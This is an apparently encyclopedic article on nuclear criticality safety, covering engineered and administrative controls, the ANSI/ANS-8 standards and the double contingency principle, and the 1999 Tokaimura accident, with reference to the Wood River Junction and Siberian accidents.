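Some tanks at Wood River Junction had to be wider than five inches. The company filled several of these with small rings of borosilicate glass, whose boron absorbs neutrons. An absorber makes a larger vessel usable, but it takes up room, and somebody has to check that it is still there and still works. The plant's licence specified how often to test and inspect the rings, and the company used them only in tanks for dilute solutions. The carbonate tank, where the July 1964 accident happened, had no rings.

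An absorber also has to be in the same place as the uranium. In December 1963, a holding vessel at the Siberian Chemical Combine went critical fifteen times in one night. The next afternoon, staff poured in 30 litres of cadmium nitrate solution, expecting the cadmium to mix with the contents and absorb neutrons. But the uranium was in an organic liquid that did not mix with the solution. The solution instead pushed this liquid out of the vessel's rounded bottom into a less compact shape, which made it subcritical. When staff began to siphon from the bottom, the organic liquid sank back into the curve and went critical again.

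### Why engineers prefer equipment to rules

All the safeguards at the carbonate tank were administrative: a concentration limit, a sampling routine, a label, a rope, and an instruction that no washing was necessary. Under the double contingency principle, an accident should require at least two independent changes in conditions, but despite these safeguards, a single mistake about one bottle was enough to cause the accident.

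Engineers therefore prefer passive engineered controls, then active ones, and use administrative controls where neither is practical. A five-inch vessel stays just as narrow when the shift, the operator or the process changes. An active device also doesn't rely on people's memory, but it can fail without anyone noticing. The holding vessel in Siberia had a level indicator that should have triggered draining before too much liquid built up, but the indicator responded only to liquids that conduct electricity. Organic liquid, which the designers had not expected there, collected undetected until the vessel went critical.

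An administrative control comes last because it works only if somebody applies it correctly every time. The operating procedures at Wood River Junction included the warning "A single mistake is one too many." Allison and colleagues concluded that rigorous obedience to the existing controls would have prevented the accident, and that training had been adequate. Bills and colleagues thought training had deserved more emphasis and criticised the lack of technical review when the process ran into trouble. The company's conclusion is true but of little use, because obedience was what had failed. With the favourable-geometry washer in place, Peabody could have picked up the wrong bottle and finished his shift unharmed. The company seems to have accepted this in practice, because the safety review it planned after the accident included "the minimizing of administrative controls".

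A plant needs some rules, if only because somebody has to decide which liquid goes into which vessel, but the layout of the equipment affects whether people follow them. Paxton advised designers in 1972 to make proper operations convenient and improper ones inconvenient (reprinted in *Nuclear Criticality Safety*, a Los Alamos training manual; Schlesser 1992). At Wood River Junction the improper operation was the more convenient one, because washing TCE safely meant rocking a heavy bottle across one's shoulders, while the dangerous tank had a motor.

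### The price and the limits of narrow vessels

Favourable geometry is expensive and reduces output. A narrow vessel holds less than a wide one of the same height, so a plant needs more vessels, with more pipes and valves between them. Before the first Soviet accident in 1953, nearly all the process vessels in what is now Russia had unfavourable geometry, because managers wanted as much output as possible. By 1968 the plants had replaced more than 95 percent of them. McLaughlin and colleagues count the replacements among the major expenses that senior managers accepted after the accidents, along with specialist staff and new measurements. The change came late, since they list ten process accidents there between 1953 and 1965. At the Siberian Chemical Combine, staff replaced large numbers of vessels between January and September 1964, just after the accident with the cadmium solution.

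Narrow vessels can also be awkward to use, which tempts people to use other vessels instead, as workers did at Tokaimura in Japan in 1999. Even when everybody uses them, narrow vessels don't protect against every accident.

Vessels that are safe individually can still go critical together if they stand too close. At Wood River Junction, the 11-litre bottles had to be at least two feet apart. The company built carts with frames that kept this distance automatically, but it had ten carts for 29 bottles on the production floor. Staff put some of the other bottles between storage shelves and left some on the floor, where they had to maintain the spacing themselves. They spaced the four-litre bottles in temporary storage by eye. The plant thus had an engineered control for each bottle, but only an administrative control for the spacing of many of them.

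Vessels can also fail. Bottle X, another bottle that staff had filled from the evaporator, was leaking at the bottom seam when investigators found it. The plant had prepared for leaks and spills with steel trays that overflowed at a depth of less than three-quarters of an inch, to keep escaped solution in a thin layer. McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that a failed vessel, together with complacency, may have caused a 1997 accident at Novosibirsk, Russia. Regulators did not know that the Novosibirsk plant had changed its criticality limits 13 years earlier.

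Finally, the solution may leave the narrow vessel without anybody pouring it. In January 1961, at a plant in Idaho, uranium solution was in a pipe about five inches across that opened into a chamber two feet wide. A bubble of compressed air, probably left from clearing a blocked line, drove the solution up into the chamber, where it went critical. The solution in the plant's 1959 accident had also come from narrow tanks. An operator was blowing air through them to mix the contents. The pressure gauge was broken, and the operator opened the valve so far that the liquid rose into a pipe and began to siphon into the large waste tank. The plant had fitted anti-siphon devices on the tanks it used routinely, but not on that line.

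## The ANSI/ANS-8 standards and the double contingency principle

In 1964, the year of the accident at Wood River Junction, American specialists published their first national standard for criticality safety. It has grown into the ANSI/ANS-8 series, eighteen documents on handling fissile material outside reactors. Volunteers write them through the American Nuclear Society (ANS), and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approves them. The main standard, ANS-8.1, has two central provisions. The first, called the process analysis, requires a plant to determine, before starting an operation, that the operation will stay subcritical under both normal and credible abnormal conditions. The second, the double contingency principle, is only a recommendation, although many plants came to treat it as the main rule. The standards committee and the federal regulator have disagreed about what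 the principle means.

### From a guide to a series of standards

The standards grew out of the *Nuclear Safety Guide*, which the company at Wood River Junction had followed. The first version, by Callihan, Ozeroff and colleagues (1956), was a classified 64-page report. Its four authors worked at Oak Ridge, Hanford, Los Alamos (Paxton) and Rocky Flats. An unclassified edition followed in 1957, and in its foreword Callihan and colleagues described their recommendations as intentionally conservative. According to the second revision of the *Nuclear safety guide*, the early versions were most useful to organisations that did little work with fissionable material, while established ones could use them as a starting point. A small laboratory can work within limits well below what the physics allows, but such limits reduce a large plant's output every day.

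Work on a national standard began around 1960, according to Bowen's *Domestic and International Consensus Standards for Nuclear Criticality Safety*, and led to the 1964 *Safety Standard for Operations with Fissionable Materials Outside Reactors*, the forerunner of ANS-8.1. Accuris' *Standards 7 through 9.9*, a vendor's catalogue, lists later editions from 1969, 1975, 1983, 1998 and 2014. Separate standards on shielded operations and on validating calculations first appeared in 1975. By 2001 the series had sixteen standards, according to McLaughlin's *Development and Application of Consensus Standards in Criticality Safety in the USA*.

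The table shows the main standards and their status in August 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Safety Consensus Committee (NCSCC) Organizational Chart* (2026).

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ANS-8.1 | General practice, including limits for simple shapes | 2014 edition, reaffirmed 2023, under revision |
| ANS-8.3 | Criticality alarms | New edition 2022 |
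| ANS-8.10 | Operations behind shielding | 2015 edition, reaffirmed 2025 |
| ANS-8.19 | Administration: the duties of managers, supervisors and safety staff | 2014 edition, reaffirmed 2024, under revision |
| ANS-8.20 | Training for people who work with the material | New edition 2025 |
| ANS-8.23 | Emergency planning and response | Reaffirmed 2024, under revision |
| ANS-8.24 | Validation of calculations | 2017 edition, reaffirmed 2023 |
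| ANS-8.26 | Training and qualification of criticality safety engineers | New edition 2024 |

The limits in ANS-8.1 apply to single vessels or pieces of simple shape, not to groups of them. Critical experiments have a separate standard, ANS-1. In May 2026 the American Nuclear Society answered a question about the standard's automatic safety devices in *ANS Issues a Response to an Inquiry on ANS-1-2000 (R2024)* (2026). Each device must be able to make the assembly subcritical by at least one dollar, a unit equal to the gap between critical and prompt critical. For uranium-235 that means bringing k down to about 0.9935. Any one device can therefore shut the assembly down with some margin, even if the others fail.

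Writing a standard takes years. *Standards Committee Report of Activities* (Murdoch and Gayler, 2025) describes how a working group drafts the text and a committee with a balance of interests votes on it while the public comments. The working group must respond to every objection. At least every five years, the American Nuclear Society has to reaffirm the standard unchanged, revise it or withdraw it. The working group on training registered its revision in 2011. Its draft received seven votes for and seven against in a ballot that opened in January 2022, then fourteen for and one against two years later. The new edition came out in 2025 and replaced a text from 1991. It covers training for the people who handle the material, while the revised ANS-8.26 covers training for the engineers who analyse it. According to the society's *Two updated standards on criticality safety published* (2025),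 those engineers should learn lessons from earlier accidents, among other things.

Reaffirmation can also keep a little-used standard active. ANS-8.6, which dates from 1983, covers subcritical measurements on plant equipment without shielding for the people nearby. When its working group asked current users for feedback, nobody replied, and the society now plans to withdraw it.

The standards are voluntary, but a 1995 law requires federal agencies to use standards of this kind unless doing so would be impractical or unlawful. DOE and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the licensing of commercial plants from the Atomic Energy Commission, both base their regulation of criticality safety on the series. The choice of verb in a standard therefore matters, because "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

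### The process analysis

ANS-8.1 requires a plant to complete the process analysis before it starts a new operation or changes an existing one. The American Nuclear Society's *ANS Issues a Response to an Inquiry on ANS-8.10-2015* (2026) confirms that this is the requirement and describes the double contingency principle as one of seven technical practices that help a plant meet it.

The rule about changes would have applied at Wood River Junction when staff began washing used TCE in the carbonate tank. The supervisor's concentration limit was safe for TCE, but he does not seem to have considered what would happen if the bottle contained something else. An analysis of abnormal conditions would have had to cover that case, because the plant kept uranium solution in identical bottles.

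DOE describes how an engineer should carry out the analysis. The engineer first learns the process, preferably by watching it, and studies the drawings and flow sheets. The engineer then estimates the normal range of each relevant parameter, such as mass or concentration, with a cautious allowance for variation, and shows that the process is subcritical throughout that range. This is the base case. Next, the engineer identifies every credible contingency, meaning a possible but unlikely change, and works out its effect.

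NRC's *Nuclear Criticality Safety Performance Requirements and Double Contingency Principle* (2005), a guide for the agency's reviewers, defines conditions as normal if they can occur without the failure of any safeguard the plant relies on. Abnormal conditions include outside events, single failures and chains in which one failure leads to another. The plant has to show that the credible combination with the highest k is subcritical. If the engineers overlook a credible condition, the plant has not met the requirement, even if that condition would have been harmless.

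Much therefore depends on the word "credible", which ANS-8.1 does not define. The standard leaves the decision to the criticality specialists and supervisors who know the operation, and allows for different decisions at different sites. NRC is more specific. It allows a plant to exclude an outside event expected less than once in a million years, or a deviation that physics makes impossible or extremely unlikely. A plant can also exclude a long sequence of unlikely human errors, provided that nobody has a reason or motive to commit them. The last condition is sensible. At Wood River Junction, pouring the contents of a bottle into the carbonate tank looked odd on paper, but the operators had a reason to do it because it saved them a tiring job.

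### Two unlikely, independent and concurrent changes

The double contingency principle is a recommendation to design a process with enough safety factors that an accident would require "at least two unlikely, independent, and concurrent changes in process conditions". The NRC explains each of these words in its guide.

An unlikely change is one that staff should expect rarely or never during the life of the plant. A valve that sticks every few months does not count, though a combination of such events might. Staff must justify calling a change unlikely by using objective features of the safeguard, such as its margin or its exposure to corrosion, as well as judgement. If an unlikely change occurs, it generally reveals a design fault that staff should correct, even if nobody was harmed.

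Two changes are independent if neither causes the other or makes it more likely. They are not independent if a single credible event, called a common-cause failure, could bring about both. The NRC warns that related actions by the same person, or with the same equipment, will generally not be independent enough. DOE's *Guide of Good Practices for Occupational Radiation Protection in Uranium Facilities* (2004) requires a plant to try to separate two contingencies if it finds that they are related.

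Two changes are "concurrent" if the first persists until the second occurs, even if they begin at different times. A leak that nobody notices for a year therefore leaves the plant one change away from an accident for the whole year. For this reason, NRC wants plants to find and correct failures in much less time than usually passes between one failure and the next.

Suppose two safeguards each fail r times a year, and each failure lasts t years. If the failures are independent and repairs are fairly quick, both safeguards will be out of action together about 2r²t times a year. If each safeguard fails once every ten years, that is about once in 18,000 years when failures last a day, and roughly once in 50 years when they last a year. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both safeguards at once, the pair fails about once in 1,000 years however fast the repairs, so even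 a rare common cause can cancel most of the benefit of a second safeguard.

One of the NRC's examples is a glovebox, a sealed cabinet in which operators handle uranium powder through gloves fixed to its wall. The box is airtight, contains dry nitrogen and has sloping ducts, all of which keep water away from the powder. Operators may bring in only small batches, and a computer records each transfer and sounds an alarm if the total exceeds the limit. An accident would require two changes: water getting in and too much powder accumulating. They qualify as independent because neither a leaking seal nor an extra batch would cause the other.

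The example depends on the material. Low-enriched uranium powder needs water or another substance that slows neutrons before it can go critical. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium can go critical dry, so too much of either might be enough to cause an accident. An engineer cannot apply the argument for one powder to another just because the safeguards are the same.

Another of NRC's cases is a process that relies on a mass limit alone and would go critical if it received three batches instead of one. A single operator makes all the transfers. An accident would again take two errors, because the operator would have to add an extra batch twice. But NRC rejects this arrangement because an operator who has misunderstood the limit, or believes that a full vessel is empty, is likely to make the second error for the same reason as the first. In a similar case at the Siberian Chemical Combine in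 1963, the paperwork for two batches in a row understated the uranium tenfold.

Using two people helps but is not always enough. NRC considers a transfer of solution from a narrow vessel to a wide one, in which the only safeguard is two operators each taking a sample to check the concentration. It does not accept this as double contingency because the samples may not be fully independent. Both could be misleading if, for instance, the tank is poorly mixed. In the version it accepts, a laboratory analyses the two samples by different methods, a supervisor keeps the key to the pump, and a detector in the pipe closes a valve if the solution is too concentrated.

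### How far below 1

Engineers usually establish that a process is subcritical by calculating k with a computer code. A result just below 1 is not good enough, because the calculation might be wrong by more than the difference. The usual rule for accepting a calculation has the form:

calculated k + allowance for bias + allowance for uncertainty ≤ 1 − margin

The NRC applies it through an upper subcritical limit, which the agency approves and the plant's licence specifies. The calculated k, including its uncertainty, must stay below that limit.

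Bias is a code's tendency to calculate k consistently too high or too low. Engineers find it by running the code on experiments with a known k, such as assemblies that were exactly critical (k = 1). If the code gives an average of 0.995 for these, it underestimates k by 0.005, and the engineer has to add that back. The allowance for uncertainty covers errors that vary from case to case. These come from imprecise measurements of the experimental materials, the random sampling of neutrons in many codes, and differences between a real tank's size and the size on the drawing.

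The final margin covers what the comparison with experiments may have missed, such as an error in the nuclear data that had little effect on those experiments. Suppose the allowance for uncertainty is 0.010 and the licence requires a margin of 0.05. With the bias of 0.005, the highest acceptable calculated k would be 0.935. A process with a calculated k of 0.94 would fail, even though the engineer's best estimate of its true k would be 0.945, well below the critical value of 1.

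None of these terms corrects for a false description of the process. An engineer could have calculated k very accurately for the carbonate tank with 11 grams of uranium, but the result would not have applied to a tank that held 2,820. NRC therefore requires the calculation to cover the worst credible value of each parameter. If a plant assumes a powder density below the highest possible value, for example, it has to control the density or check it by sampling.

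A plant can also express the margin in quantities operators can measure, by setting a limit at some fraction of the critical mass or critical width. This is more practical on the shop floor, and it avoids the problem that the same difference in k can correspond to very different amounts of material in different processes. NRC also accepts limits from standards it has endorsed, and from widely used handbooks if the plant follows their restrictions.

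The method depends on validation, the comparison of calculations with experiments. The experiments have to resemble the process, because a code can be accurate for one kind of system and wrong for another. The chance that a neutron splits a nucleus, is absorbed without splitting it, or passes by depends on the neutron's speed. An experiment with uranium dissolved in plenty of water mainly tests the data for slow neutrons, so it reveals little about errors in the data for fast neutrons, which matter more in dry metal. The NRC lists relying on a calculation outside the range supported by the validation experiments as one way to fail the requirement, whatever value of k the calculation gives.

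When no experiment matches the process, DOE allows engineers to interpolate between existing experiments or extrapolate from them. Extrapolation is weaker, since there is no measurement beyond the point being estimated to reveal a mistake. DOE also suggests software that compares how sensitive k is to the same nuclear data in the experiment and in the process. The software needs estimates of the errors in those data, and DOE cautions that the analyst should understand how good the estimates are.

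The shortage of experiments also affects standards writers. ANS-8.12, on mixtures of plutonium and uranium, dates from 1987, and a revision has been under way since about 2007. Murdoch and Gayler report that the working group has calculated six new sets of subcritical data but found too few suitable experiments in one range of neutron energies. It is still trying to validate its results. More computing power would not solve this shortage, which supports Malenfant's view that analysis must not replace experiments.

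### What the federal rules require

The NRC's regulations for fuel plants are in Part 70 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR), and three provisions apply to criticality. Section 70.61(b) requires plants to make credible events with severe consequences "highly unlikely" or to make them less severe. This normally covers a criticality accident, because one could give a worker more than 100 rem. Section 70.61(d), which resembles the process analysis in ANS-8.1, requires every nuclear process to be subcritical under normal and credible abnormal conditions, with an approved margin, and makes prevention the primary means of protection. Section 70.64 requires the designers of new facilities and processes to follow the double contingency principle. Many older plants had already promised to follow it in their licences.

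The overlap between the two parts of 70.61 came from a compromise. While the NRC was drafting the rules, industry representatives asked it not to class criticality accidents as high-consequence events and not to attach numerical likelihoods to double contingency. The agency removed explicit mention of criticality from 70.61(b) and wrote 70.61(d) instead. Its staff meant this to leave a single requirement for criticality, but under the final text 70.61(d) applies "in addition to" 70.61(b). The NRC conceded in its 2005 guide that a literal reading did not support the staff's intent.

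The guide resolves the problem by arguing that 70.61(d) is the stricter rule. A plant that prevents criticality accidents also prevents the resulting deaths, so it satisfies both rules. But a plant could protect its workers with thick walls and still have criticality accidents behind them. The NRC wanted to rule out that approach because, in its view, plants should avoid an accidental chain reaction regardless of the dose anyone receives.

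Following the double contingency principle can be enough to satisfy these rules, depending on how a plant does it. Tripp, in *Nuclear Criticality Safety Performance Requirements*, a presentation for the NRC, notes that the agency had accepted a variety of arrangements, some of them too weak for the new rules. The agency did not declare those unacceptable as double contingency, but a plant could no longer rely on them alone to show compliance. To rely on double contingency alone, a plant must formally designate the safeguards it depends on, keep them reliable, and show that the process is still subcritical, with an acceptable margin, after the first of the two changes.

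NRC gives examples of safeguards that are too weak, such as having an operator judge a solution's concentration by its colour, or confirm that a tank is "essentially empty", which two careful people could interpret differently. A glovebox's mass limit is also too weak if it is almost as high as the smallest critical mass, because a small error could then bring the contents to that mass. A single safeguard can satisfy the rules if it is strong enough. NRC's example is a thick-walled vessel of favourable geometry, in surroundings that cannot corrode it, with no credible way for the contents to leak or collect elsewhere.

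Industry also objected to how much of the standards the NRC wanted to make binding. Killar (1999) wrote *Comments on the June, 1999 Draft Version of NUREG-1520* for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's policy organisation. He counted nineteen places where the draft review plan asked applicants to commit to the requirements of an ANS-8 standard. He argued that a plant should have to follow only the broad principles and the details that its own safety analysis showed to be important. This would spare plants some irrelevant work, but it would also make what the standards require depend on the quality of the safety analysis, which the standards are supposed to control.

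### Changes or controls

The NRC and the standards committee disagree about what an engineer should count when applying the double contingency principle. In 2009 the committee published a clarification in the society's magazine, *Nuclear News*, saying that the principle applies to changes in process conditions and not to controls or their failure. Even a plant with several controls against the same change would not meet the principle if that change alone could cause an accident.

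One of the NRC's approved examples illustrates the difference. A wide tank contains glass rings that absorb neutrons, but the rings are adequate only up to a certain uranium concentration. A detector in the pipe closes a valve if the solution is too concentrated. The NRC treats the rings and the detector together as double contingency. Critics of its approach count only one contingency, because concentrated solution in the tank could go critical despite the rings. The NRC kept such examples in its 2010 review plan, after the committee's clarification.

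The NRC's general explanation is closer to the committee's view than its examples are. Its 2005 guide says that the principle calls for two changes, and that preventing them may take one control, two, or more. The NRC does not require safeguards on two different parameters, but it prefers them because two controls on one parameter are hard to make fully independent. DOE is stricter, and takes the intent of ANS-8.1 to be that a plant should control two independent parameters. On this reading, a process does not meet the principle if a criticality accident is credible and the plant controls only one parameter, though DOE can approve such cases.

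Wood River Junction is good evidence for counting changes rather than controls. An engineer who counted controls at the carbonate tank would have found five, from the concentration limit to the rope. All five were meant to keep concentrated solution out of that one tank, and nothing protected the operator once it was inside. The NRC could reply that its guide would also reject such weak controls, and that two strong controls on one parameter may be better than a strong control on one parameter and a weak control on another. That is true, and some processes have only one parameter that a plant can control. But the NRC's approach leaves more room for error, because it requires engineers to prove that controls are independent in the situation where a common cause is most likely.

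The dispute affected the next edition of ANS-8.1. Bowen and Brown (2015), in *An overview of the 2014 revision of ANSI/ANS-8.1-2014*, write that the working group had planned to clarify the two provisions and calculate new limits for uranium enriched to less than 10 percent. After a request for clarification in 2009, the group worked almost entirely on the wording and postponed the calculations. It drew on specialists from fourteen sites, many of which had been using the language of double contingency to carry out the process analysis. The new edition added two definitions and an appendix that again emphasizes the requirement to stay subcritical.

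Bowen and Brown also explain that the requirement is broader because a single credible event can change several process conditions at once. An earthquake, for example, might push containers together and break a water pipe above them. An engineer who looked only for pairs of independent changes could miss this by treating the closer spacing and the flooding as two separate contingencies. In the process analysis, the engineer starts from the earthquake and checks whether the system stays subcritical through everything that follows. In most cases the two approaches lead to the same answer, since two unlikely and independent changes at the same time are generally not credible.

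British plants, like American ones, have found the principle difficult to apply. *Application of the double-contingency principle within BNFL* (1995) describes its use at British Nuclear Fuels, which ran the Sellafield site, and discusses several problems the company's assessors had encountered.

### Judgement or probability

"Unlikely" and "credible" are both statements about probability, but the standards committee has preferred to rely on judgement rather than assign them numbers. The NRC uses a numerical threshold of once in a million years for outside events, but mostly descriptive criteria for human error and equipment. It points out that the likelihood of an accident is never zero, so even a rule that forbids criticality has to allow some small chance of it.

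The argument for numerical estimates is that they make disagreements visible. If one site treats a flood as credible and a similar site does not, an outsider can compare their estimates and ask for the evidence. If staff rely on judgement alone, they may judge an event not credible because guarding against it would be expensive. At Wood River Junction, the company's assurance that no uranium would enter the carbonate tank proved wrong within months of the plant's opening.

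Failure probabilities would be hard to obtain. Engineers can test a valve a thousand times, but they cannot measure how often an operator will mistake one bottle for another in a process that has not started. A precise figure based on a guess may also discourage people from looking for causes that the calculation leaves out. Multiplying two small probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, and that is usually in doubt.

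Counting safeguards cannot replace either method. DOE warns engineers not to declare an accident incredible merely because it meets a formula, such as requiring three concurrent contingencies or the failure of four controls. They have to justify the conclusion from the features of the actual process.

The argument has continued in the latest revisions. A notice on the cover of the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Safety in Operations with Fissionable Materials Outside Reactors* (2014) warns that the standard may not reflect recent industry work on using risk estimates in decisions. Bowen reports that earthquakes are a particular problem, because DOE's rules require plants to preclude a criticality accident in any natural event that safety analysts consider credible. A DOE advisory group proposed new wording in 2016, but the working group for ANS-8.1 has not settled the matter.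 The working group is also considering calculations from Oak Ridge that check the existing subcritical limits. A proposed international standard on risk assessment has been in preliminary drafts for years. It would cover reducing overall risk but not assessing subcriticality, which seems the right scope while good data on human error are scarce.

### One contingency behind shielding

ANS-8.10 relaxes the double contingency principle where shielding or distance protects people. If a plant meets the standard's conditions, it is allowed to operate even though a single unlikely change could cause a criticality accident. The shielding should limit the dose to 10 rem for anyone outside the shielded area, and to 0.5 rem for anyone outside the restricted area around it. Distance can replace some or all of the shielding, as it did at Los Alamos after 1946.

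The reasoning is that the standards exist to protect people. In earlier process accidents behind shielding, the main consequences were interrupted work and the cost of dealing with it. Managers who are prepared to accept those consequences may also accept a higher chance of an accident. The appendix to ANS-8.1 adds that spending on criticality risks should be consistent with spending on other hazards with similar consequences.

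Plants should keep operations that rely on this exception to a minimum. Where prevention depends mainly on rules, they should write their procedures so that no single inadvertent departure from them can cause an accident. For example, if an operator forgets to add a neutron absorber, that mistake alone should not set off a chain reaction, even behind a thick wall.

In 2026 someone asked the society whether this contradicted ANS-8.1, which requires every process to stay subcritical under credible abnormal conditions. The society replied that it did not, because managers may define "credible" less strictly when shielding protects people. This strains the word, since concrete around a pipe doesn't make a leak less likely and changes only the harm. It would be clearer to say that ANS-8.10 allows some credible accidents because they should not seriously injure anyone.

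The NRC is stricter in 70.61(d), even though it endorsed an earlier edition of ANS-8.10, at least in part, in 1998. It accepts that prevention alone may be insufficient on "extraordinarily rare occasions", but the plant must then show convincingly that there is no practicable alternative. The positions differ because the society's standard treats a contained chain reaction mainly as an economic loss, while the regulator treats even a contained one as a failure of control that the plant should prevent.

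Both depend on where people are. When anyone enters the shielded area, for example to do maintenance, ANS-8.10 no longer applies and the plant must meet the ordinary criteria of ANS-8.1. The 1963 accident at Sarov shows why this rule is needed, because the two men were beside the machine instead of behind its shielding.

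## The Tokaimura accident of 1999

On 30 September 1999, workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, a village 120 kilometres north-east of Tokyo, were blending uranium solution in a tank about as wide as the one at Wood River Junction. The tank's limit was 2.4 kilograms of uranium, and they had put in nearly seven times that much when the solution went critical. The reaction lasted about twenty hours, and two workers died. The plant had mass limits and some vessels of favourable geometry, but its staff had been moving away from the licensed procedure for years. The company and the regulator had both ruled out such an accident.

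### A small building for special orders

JCO, a subsidiary of Sumitomo Metal Mining, owned the plant and mostly processed uranium enriched to less than 5 percent for ordinary power reactors. The accident happened in a separate, much smaller building. According to the IAEA's *Report on the Preliminary Fact Finding Mission Following the Accident* (1999), JCO used the building for about two months a year, mainly to supply Joyo, an experimental reactor. Joyo needed uranium enriched to 18.8 percent, so each kilogram contained about four to six times as much uranium-235 as the material JCO's staff usually handled.

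The 1984 licence required staff to dissolve uranium powder in nitric acid in a dissolution tank, one batch of up to 2.4 kilograms at a time. The solution then went into a column narrow enough to keep it subcritical. Further along the line, staff could turn the solution back into a solid in a precipitation tank 45 centimetres wide and 61 centimetres high, surrounded by a jacket of cooling water. This tank's shape would not keep the solution subcritical, so its safety depended on the mass limit and on the column, which controlled how much solution reached it.

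### How the shortcuts accumulated

Joyo's operator wanted the solution in uniform lots of 40 litres. *Judgement on JCO Criticality Accident*, by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Tokyo group critical of the nuclear industry, explains that each laboratory analysis took several days. A uniform lot needed only one analysis instead of one for each batch. But a lot contained about 14.5 kilograms of uranium, six times the batch limit, so JCO had to make the solution in small batches and then find a way to mix them.

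From 1986, staff mixed the batches by dividing them among small steel cans. In the 1990s they began using the storage column instead, which was quicker and still safe because of its shape. It is unclear whether the licence covered this. McLaughlin and colleagues treat the column as part of the authorised procedure, while CNIC says the safety review did not examine any of the blending methods.

Staff also began dissolving the powder in open ten-litre steel buckets, which saved about an hour. JCO wrote this into an in-house manual without asking the regulator. The IAEA dates the change to November 1996. NRC (2000), a review of the accident by the American regulator, dates the manual to 1997 and says that staff had started departing from the approved procedure several years earlier. The manufacturing and quality assurance divisions approved the manual, but the safety management division never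 reviewed it. Company spokesmen later told the press that the company had not submitted the manual because it knew the regulator would not approve it.

A bucket containing one batch was within the mass limit, so this shortcut did not cause the accident. But it meant the company's instructions contradicted its licence, which gave workers little reason to treat the remaining steps as fixed.

The last shortcut was to blend the whole lot in the precipitation tank, which even the in-house manual did not allow. McLaughlin and colleagues trace this to the design of the column. Its drain cock was only about ten centimetres above the floor, which made it hard to fill the product containers. The tank was easier to empty, and it had a motorised stirrer, like the vessel in the Wood River Junction accident.

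The workers were poorly prepared to recognise the danger. JCO had not run the process for about three years and had laid off roughly a third of its workforce within the past year. It then received the order for Joyo and was under pressure to deliver on schedule. Two of the three workers had never done the job, and the third had only a few months' experience. JCO had no specific training requirements for criticality safety. Uranium is more likely to go critical in solution than as powder, because the water slows the neutrons down, but according to CNIC, defendants at the later trial testified that they had believed the opposite.

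### Seven batches

On 29 September the workers dissolved four batches and poured them into the precipitation tank. It then held 9.6 kilograms of uranium, four times the limit, but did not go critical. They added two more batches the next morning. For the seventh, one worker stood on steps and poured the solution from a small container, while another stood on the floor and held a funnel. The third was at a desk a few metres away. At about 10:35, with 183 grams of uranium left to pour, the solution went critical. The tank held about 16.6 kilograms of uranium in about 45 litres of solution.

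Each batch complied with the limit while it was in the bucket, but the workers broke the limit by combining the batches. The limit included a generous margin, since even six batches together stayed subcritical. Such a margin protects against a miscounted batch, but it could not protect workers who planned to put every batch into one vessel. It also let them go far over the limit without any sign that something was wrong.

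The workers saw a blue-white flash, and one lost consciousness a few minutes later. Investigators reported the workers' doses in gray equivalent (GyEq), which adjusts for the greater biological harm from neutrons. One GyEq does about as much harm as 100 rad of gamma rays. The most heavily exposed worker received stem cells from his sister's blood and died after 82 days. The second most exposed received a transplant of umbilical-cord blood and died after 210 days. The third worker left hospital after almost three months.

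The table combines these doses with other people's doses, which come from McLaughlin and colleagues and from the official Japanese inquiry, the Nuclear Safety Commission's *A Summary of the Report of the Criticality Accident Investigation Committee* (1999). The lower doses are in millisieverts (mSv). One mSv is a tenth of a rem, and the annual limit for radiation workers was 50 mSv.

| People exposed | Estimated dose |
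|---|---|
| Worker holding the funnel | 16–20 GyEq |
| Worker pouring | 6–10 GyEq |
| Worker at the desk | 1–4.5 GyEq |
| 24 JCO staff who ended the reaction | up to about 120 mSv |
| Three ambulance crew | 6.2–13 mSv |
| Seven people working near the site fence | 6.4–15 mSv |
| About 200 evacuated residents | about 90 percent below 5 mSv, none above 25 mSv |

### Twenty hours to stop the reaction

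McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that the first spike produced 4 to 8 × 10<sup>16</sup> fissions out of a total of 2.5 × 10<sup>18</sup>, so more than 96 percent took place after the spike that injured the workers. The power fell by only about half over the next 17 hours. Water in the cooling jacket reflected neutrons back into the solution, which helped keep it critical.

Gamma alarms sounded at once, and everyone left the buildings. Staff found high gamma readings at the assembly point too, suspected a criticality accident, and moved further away. They could not easily tell whether the reaction was continuing. Kanamori, a specialist who advised at the site, writes in *JCO criticality accident termination operation* (2001) that JCO had no neutron detectors and no equipment for ending a reaction because it had not anticipated one. According to the IAEA, outside experts first measured neutrons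 at the site boundary at about 17:05, six and a half hours after the accident began. The readings reached about 4 mSv an hour and showed that the reaction was continuing.

Specialists then ran a computer model, and the results suggested that draining the cooling jacket could stop the reaction. At a meeting that began at 23:15, officials decided to try it. JCO workers could reach the pipes from outside the building. They went in small teams for two or three minutes at a time, the first team only to take photographs. Opening the drain valve released little water, so they broke the pipe. The power fell to about a quarter but then levelled off. At about 06:15 they forced out more water with argon gas, and the reaction stopped. To keep the solution subcritical, workers then pumped in boric acid, which absorbs neutrons. It came from a research site ten kilometres away because JCO had none.

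The Japanese response followed the advice from the Wood River Junction accident, to plan before touching the system, and nobody set off another large burst by disturbing the tank. But JCO's staff had no instruments, materials or plan of their own, so the reaction continued while they waited for all three. Some of the people who stopped the reaction received more than the 100 mSv limit for emergency work, according to the WISE Uranium Project, which tracks the uranium industry.

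### The people nearby

JCO called an ambulance within ten minutes but did not tell the crew that this was a nuclear accident, and the crew arrived without dosimeters. JCO first reported the accident to the Science and Technology Agency, the national regulator, at 11:19.

At about 15:00, without advice from the national or prefectural government, the mayor of Tokaimura recommended that everyone within 350 metres leave. The mayor knew that JCO had evacuated its own staff and that the company wanted people nearby to leave too. The only radiation figure available was a gamma reading of 0.84 mSv an hour at the site boundary. This greatly understated the danger, as later measurements near the site showed that the neutron dose was several times as high as the gamma dose. In all, 161 people left, the last of them shortly after 20:00.

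The prefecture advised the 310,000 people within ten kilometres to stay indoors at 22:30 and lifted the advice the next afternoon. Radiation from the tank was a threat only close by. The dose rate at 350 metres was about one-eightieth of that at the boundary, and at one kilometre it was about one fourteen-thousandth. The wider advice was a precaution against radioactive gases, which escaped only in trace amounts. The Nuclear Safety Commission judged the mayor's decision correct and the national government's initial response inadequate. Residents could return home on the evening of 2 October, after workers had stacked sandbags and other shielding around the building.

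### An accident the licence had ruled out

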